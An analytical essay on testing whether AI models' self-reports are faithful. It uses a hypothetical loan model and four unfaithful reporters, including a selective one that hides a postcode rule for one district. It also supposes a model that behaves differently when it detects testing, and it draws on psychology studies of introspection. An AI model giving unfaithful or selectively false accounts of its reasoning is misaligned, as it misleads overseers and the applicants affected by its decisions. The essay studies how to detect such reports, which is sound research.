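Training a latent reasoner to forecast its own behaviour would require fresh labels. Coconut became much less responsive to edits over one stretch of its training, so labels collected at the start would often have been wrong by the end. While training Qwen3 8B to forecast, the CHIVE researchers penalised departures from the original model, which kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty did not make the forecasts more accurate, but it kept the original labels valid, and testers could try the same with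 a latent reasoner.

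## Which tests a fluent but unfaithful reporter can pass

The bank's tests catch some kinds of unfaithful reporter far more easily than others. The hardest to catch is a reporter that describes a process that would produce all of the model's decisions but isn't the one the model uses.

### Four unfaithful reporters

Suppose four reporters explain the loan model's decisions, all equally fluently. Two of them appeared in the paraphrase test. The stock reporter always cites the debts, and the file-based reporter picks out something in each application that would justify the decision.

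People sometimes invent fitting reasons too. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials the experimenters trick participants into believing they chose the other face, and the participants explain why that one is more attractive.

The behaviour-based reporter has studied thousands of the model's decisions and found an account that reproduces them: "I take the debts as a percentage of income, add 100 points if the postcode is on my list, and refuse anyone who scores more than 40." Applicant A scores 125, B 60, C 25 and D 160, so the account matches the model's decision each time. But the model checks the postcode first and looks at the debts only if the postcode is not listed, so it never adds up a score.

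The selective reporter reports accurately on nearly all applicants, including most from listed postcodes. For applicants from one listed district, it omits the postcode rule and attributes the decision to their debts.

Training a reporter to do well on tests of changed inputs or later choices may easily produce a behaviour-based reporter, because any account that gives the right predictions scores well. *Would this change your answer?* trained models to forecast how edits would change their behaviour, and accordingly does not claim that they used introspection.

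### How the four reporters score

In this table, a reporter passes a test if its score looks like a faithful reporter's.

| Test | Stock | File-based | Behaviour-based | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the answer | Passes: high debts are a reason for any refusal | Passes: it picks a reason to suit the decision | Passes: the process it describes leads to the decision | Passes: its false reasons also support the decision |
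| Paraphrase agreement, raw | Passes: its reason never changes | Passes: the same file suggests the same reason | Passes: it applies one account whatever the wording | Passes: it gives the same reason, true or false, each time |
| Paraphrase agreement, corrected | Fails: every refused applicant gets the same reason | Passes: its reasons vary with the file | Passes: the points come from different factors for different applicants | Passes: most of its reasons are specific to the applicant |
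| Changed inputs | Weak: it helps only where debts decide the case | Weak: changing the invented cause rarely changes the decision | Passes: its account predicts the model's decisions | Passes on average, but misleads observers about one district |
| Later choices | Weak: observers learn only one of the model's two rules | Weak: observers learn about factors that the model ignores | Passes, as long as the model's behaviour stays the same | Passes on average, but fails for new applicants from that district |
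| Advantage over an outsider's report | Fails: an outsider would also blame the debts | Fails: an outsider can invent equally good reasons from the same file | Passes: the outsider hasn't seen the model's other decisions | Passes on average, but has no advantage for that district |

The unfaithful reporter in the earlier examples was a stock reporter. It had an NSG of 13 per cent and beat the base rate on later choices, because the model does use debts. A stock reason that was true more often would have scored higher, so a stock reporter can get a positive score on both tests. It fails the comparison with an outsider, because anyone can guess a stock reason.

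The file-based reporter passes every test that leaves the application unchanged. Neither a judge, nor rewording, nor the correction for agreement between applicants exposes it. Testers can catch it only by changing the factor it named or by checking its reasons against new decisions.

The behaviour-based reporter passes every test and can outscore a faithful reporter. For the eight changes to applicant A that the testers tried earlier, the faithful report, "I refuse everyone from this postcode", let the observer predict five decisions, all correctly. An observer who read the points account would predict all eight and get seven right, missing only the move to another listed postcode. The points account scores higher because it describes the whole rule, whereas a faithful report of A's refusal covers only the part that the model used on A.

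### The same answers from different steps

The behaviour-based reporter succeeds because different processes can produce the same behaviour. To work out 17 × 24, one model might add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, which is 340 + 68. Another might multiply 17 by 25 and subtract the extra 17, which is 425 − 17. Both get 408. If the first model reports using the second model's method, an observer who believes the report will still predict 408, as in the earlier example of 25 × 12.

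The argument applies to any test that uses only inputs, reports and answers. Let $f_P(x)$ be the answer that process $P$ gives to input $x$, and let $S(r, f)$ be the score of a report $r$ on a model whose answers follow $f$. Then

$$f_P(x) = f_Q(x) \text{ for every } x \;\Longrightarrow\; S(r, f_P) = S(r, f_Q)$$

If two processes $P$ and $Q$ give the same answer to every input, a report $r$ that describes $P$ gets the same score for a model that runs $P$ as for one that runs $Q$, even though it is false of the second model. The same holds when answers are partly random, if $P$ and $Q$ give each answer with the same probability. A better observer or more changed inputs would not help, because nothing the observer sees distinguishes the two models.

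The argument applies equally to latent reasoning, since it doesn't depend on how the model computes its answers. If anything, latent reasoning makes the problem harder, because testers have no written steps, even incomplete ones, to compare with the model's report.

### When mistakes reveal the process

An obvious reply is that different processes rarely give the same answer in every case, because they go wrong in different ways. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4 will answer 340 if it forgets the last step. A model that rounds 24 up to 25 will answer 425 if it forgets the last step. If they get the sign of the last step wrong instead, they will answer 272 and 442 respectively.

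A few mistakes of this kind can be strong evidence. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes on a set of multiplications, and in three of them its answer is too high by exactly the amount that it should have subtracted. Suppose also that a model that rounds up makes this slip in 30 per cent of its mistakes, while a model that splits the number hits the same wrong answer by accident in 1 per cent. The mistakes then favour rounding up by a factor of

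$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.01}\right)^3 \left(\frac{0.70}{0.99}\right)^7 \approx 2{,}400$$

Unusual inputs can also reveal differences between the loan model and the points account, which agree on all ordinary applications. Suppose testers enter debts of −28,000, as if the applicant's accounts were in credit, along with an income of 40,000 and a listed postcode. The account gives −70 + 100 = 30 points and predicts an approval, but the model refuses the application without using the debt figure.

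Psychologists have used people's choices to identify how they decide. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and traffic noise. Someone who weighs all nine attributes and someone who looks only at size will often choose the same home, but not when the larger one is worse in every other way. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of each candidate method to each person's choices and took the best-fitting model to show that person's method. They also simulated decision-makers with known methods and confirmed that the fitting recovered those methods.

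The reply has several limits. Morris and colleagues could find the best method only from a short list, drawn from decades of research on human choice, which included a full weighing of the attributes and combinations of three common shortcuts. Nobody has a comparable list for latent reasoning, and the methods people would put on it, such as splitting a number or rounding it up, may not include the one a model uses.

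Good models make few mistakes. If a model gets one multiplication in a thousand wrong, testers need about 10,000 problems to collect ten mistakes. Unusual inputs produce mistakes faster, but they may push the model into a different process from the one it normally uses. For example, a model that refuses an applicant with negative debts might do so only because it refuses any application that seems to contain a typing error.

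The reporter can also adapt its account to pass a test. If the points account gave 1,000 points for a listed postcode instead of 100, it would pass the test with negative debts, and testers would need a much stranger application to expose it. Each new kind of test narrows the range of false accounts that can pass, but a false account that matches the model's behaviour on all of them will still pass. Some differences between accounts, such as whether the model worked out 340 before or after 68, may never affect an answer.

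### Whether the same predictions mean the same reasoning

Much work on faithfulness assumes that different processes can't produce identical behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how researchers tested explanations and found three assumptions behind the tests. One, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state it to make it explicit and leave its merits for later.

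They draw two consequences from it. An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, which is the idea behind having an observer predict the model's answers. An explanation method is also unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

The assumption combines two claims, and only the first is safe. The first is that models which reason in the same way should make the same predictions. It supports the first consequence, that a report which predicts the wrong decision when correctly applied can't be a complete and accurate description of the process. The second claim is that models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. The product 17 × 24 is a counterexample, because one model can compute it as 340 + 68 and another as 425 − 17. The second consequence depends on this claim, so it leads to the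 absurd result that a reporter would count as unfaithful for truthfully giving different explanations for the two models.

Under a related assumption in the survey, the Prediction Assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The loan model violates this assumption too. Applicants B and D have identical finances and the model refuses both, but it refuses B because of the debts and D because of the postcode.

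Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give another argument against the Model Assumption in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Language models are partly random, so the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Taken literally, the assumption implies that the model reasoned differently each time, even if the runs differed only in the random choice of the final token. They raise a similar problem for the Prediction Assumption, because changes that look trivial to people, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. They conclude that testers shouldn't treat a single run as decisive.

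That advice is sound, but the objection is less serious than the multiplication example. Testers can get round it by comparing how often each answer occurs over many runs. The safe claim, that the same reasoning gives the same predictions, then holds for random models if the predictions are about these frequencies. This doesn't support the other claim, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, because two different processes can produce the same mix of answers. Randomness may even help testers a little, because repeated runs reveal rarer answers, including some of the mistakes that distinguish one process from another.

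### How people explain their own choices

The comparison with an outsider's report has a long history in psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one experiment, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

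Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's accounts with the predictions of "observers" who had only read a description of the situation. The clearest results come from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

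The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each of the five things had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked her. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing average ratings across versions of the file. The table shows the correlations.

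| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose predictions correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both were applying the same everyday theories about what influences people, and that the readers were right only where those theories were right, which makes the readers file-based reporters in the terms used here.

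Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter standard for awareness than correctness. A report must be more accurate than the predictions of observers who know only the general situation. The bank's testers apply the same standard when they compare the loan model's reports with an outsider's.

In the best-known reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, published a year later, Smith and Miller object that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's thesis as stated, partly because they never define the processes that people supposedly can't report. Smith and Miller also object to a definition of causes that leaves participants no way to identify them. In the job applicant experiment, for example, the real effects were differences between groups, but each reader had seen only one version of the file. Smith and Miller add that several of the studies used the wrong statistical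 tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own processes. The original analysis may well have missed something, since each correlation rests on only five factors.

A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), objects to using the similarity between participants and observers as evidence at all. The argument from identical behaviour supports this objection, because two groups can reach the same answers in different ways. The readers might have known by introspection what influenced their ratings of intelligence, while the observers guessed correctly. The comparison therefore can't rule out introspection, though it shows that there is no need to assume it.

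More recent experiments are more favorable to introspection. In the study of rental homes, participants also reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. These reports had an average correlation of 0.80 with the weights that Morris and colleagues inferred from the choices. In a version with films, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This comparison is much stronger than Nisbett and Wilson's because the observers had seen all 100 choices.

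The conditions made accurate reporting easier, though. The researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Even without the people who used one attribute, the average correlation was 0.75. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker but real connection for the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson studied. Across 11 well-known biases, people's reports of how much each had influenced them correlated at 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual influence.

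None of this shows how well a latent reasoner can report its steps. The human studies do offer useful methods, especially the idea of an outside observer who has seen the whole record of choices. Such an observer would do as well as the behaviour-based reporter, which beats an outsider who has seen only one application.

### Self-knowledge without access to the run

Suppose the loan model's reports are more accurate than an outsider's. Nisbett and Wilson anticipated this result and argued that people might produce it without any access to their own mental processes. A man who knows that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back can explain his reaction to one of them better than an observer could. He can do this from what he remembers about himself, without seeing how the reaction came about.

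Morris and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their participants might have had private theories about themselves, such as a New Yorker's belief that she will accept a small home in a good location. If so, observers from a similar background would have shared some of these theories and should have done better, but they didn't. This result rules out only theories that people with similar backgrounds share, and a person may know plenty about her own habits that such observers don't.

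The steps a model takes on a particular run can differ from its usual ones. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by splitting in 70 per cent of runs and by rounding up in 30 per cent. A reporter that always reports splitting, based on this habit, will describe the process correctly in 70 per cent of runs. If it instead varied its reports in the same proportions, without regard to the run, it would be correct in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. An observer would predict 408 from either report, since both methods give that answer. Both reporters would also draw on information about the model's preferred method that an uninformed outsider would lack.

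Mayne and colleagues measured a small lead for a model's own explanations over those of other models, which delivered about nine-tenths of the gain. That lead could come from knowledge of this kind. To show that a report describes a particular run, testers would have to find runs in which the same model took different latent steps to the same answer, and check that the report changed with the steps. They can't identify such runs from behaviour alone, because the behaviour is the same.

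A reporter may have access to some intermediate results of a run but not to the process that produced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. That may well have been true, but it didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's name. He had mistaken an intermediate result for the process. A latent reasoner that correctly reported the numbers 340 and 68 would also be reporting intermediate results. Its report would be more informative than a stock reason, but it wouldn't show how the model had found those numbers or whether it had used them.

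### What an average score can hide

The selective reporter poses a different problem because most of its reports are true. Suppose the testers make 1,000 changes to applications, and 20 of them move an applicant out of the district that the reporter lies about. The table shows how many decisions an observer predicts correctly.

| What the observer reads | 980 other changes | 20 moves out of the district | All 1,000 | NSG |
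|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 696 | 4 | 700 | – |
| Selective report | 882 | 2 | 884 | 61% |
| Faithful report | 882 | 18 | 900 | 67% |

An NSG of 61 per cent would be excellent, since none of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored above 37 per cent. The testers have no faithful report to compare it with, so the figure would not make them suspicious. But the NSG for the district itself is −12.5 per cent, so the observer would do better to ignore the report.

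Testers can look for such gaps by working out the share of reports that mislead when a given feature changes, $m_1$, and the share that mislead when it stays the same, $m_0$. Mayne and colleagues call the ratio of the two the relative risk:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The selective reporter misleads the observer in 18 of the 20 moves out of the district and in 98 of the 980 other changes, so the relative risk is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The relative risks for the real models were much lower. On the income data, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five observers when two people differed in education, and 1.25 times when they differed in occupation. The models' weaknesses seem to have covered broad groups of cases and raised the risk only modestly, with none as sharply defined as the hidden district.

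This check works only if the testers have recorded the right feature. If they know each applicant's region but not the district, the 18 failures will be scattered among hundreds of other cases. The test also needs enough cases from the hidden subject. If a subject makes up 0.5 per cent of applications, a random sample of 100 has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. A sample needs about 600 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and a single failure looks like noise.

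Comparing the report with an outside model's can also fail to expose an unfaithful reporter, because both models may mislead people in the same way, making the reporter look no worse than average. In the driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures, then dropped it when the men and women changed places. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it must fail for some inputs. They regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks and particular regions of the input. For the bank, this would mean publishing a score for each group of applicants, with the number of cases behind it, and making no claim about groups the testers didn't sample.

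### Whether prediction is enough

The behaviour-based reporter may seem harmless. If its account predicts every decision, the bank's staff know who will get a loan and what an applicant could do to change the outcome. Mayne and colleagues base their whole measure on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They compare explanations to the simple models that researchers fit to a complex model's behaviour around one input, which are useful if they predict well, whether or not the complex model works the same way. *Would this change your answer?* states that its explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

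For many purposes, this defence is right. Someone who uses a model to multiply numbers has no reason to care whether it splits them or rounds them up. A false account that predicts well is far more useful than a true one too vague to predict anything. Testers can also apply the standard today, to models whose latent steps nobody can read.

However, predictions of a model's behavior are less valuable if the overseer can run the model. *Would this change your answer?* notes that this applies to its own test, since anyone with access to the model can try an edit instead of asking what effect the edit would have. A report becomes valuable when it names a cause that nobody had thought to test, and a selective reporter withholds that kind of information.

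A report can also help people predict a model even when what it says about the model is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions even though every highlight is false. A loan reporter could raise its NSG in the same way by writing longer reports when a decision was close, because observers would learn to predict a changed decision after a long report.

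An account that only matches behaviour may also fail as soon as someone alters the model. Suppose an engineer finds where the loan model stores its 40 per cent limit on debts and raises it to 130 per cent. According to the points account, which has predicted every decision correctly so far, applicant A, with 125 points, should now get a loan. But the model still refuses A because it checks the postcode before the limit. The account may similarly fail when the model moves to a new setting, especially if the model's latent steps include a check for whether it is being tested, because the behaviour the testers saw would not show what it does elsewhere.

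Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by how well they help people make decisions and take action. They want this to supplement faithfulness, not replace it, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since an applicant could safely act on the points account when deciding whether to pay off a debt. It is more convincing when people must answer for how a decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

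The same issue arises with Applicant D, whose debts are 60 per cent of income. With debts that high, the bank's model would have refused D at any postcode. Correctly predicting those refusals doesn't show whether the model turned down D's actual application because of the address.
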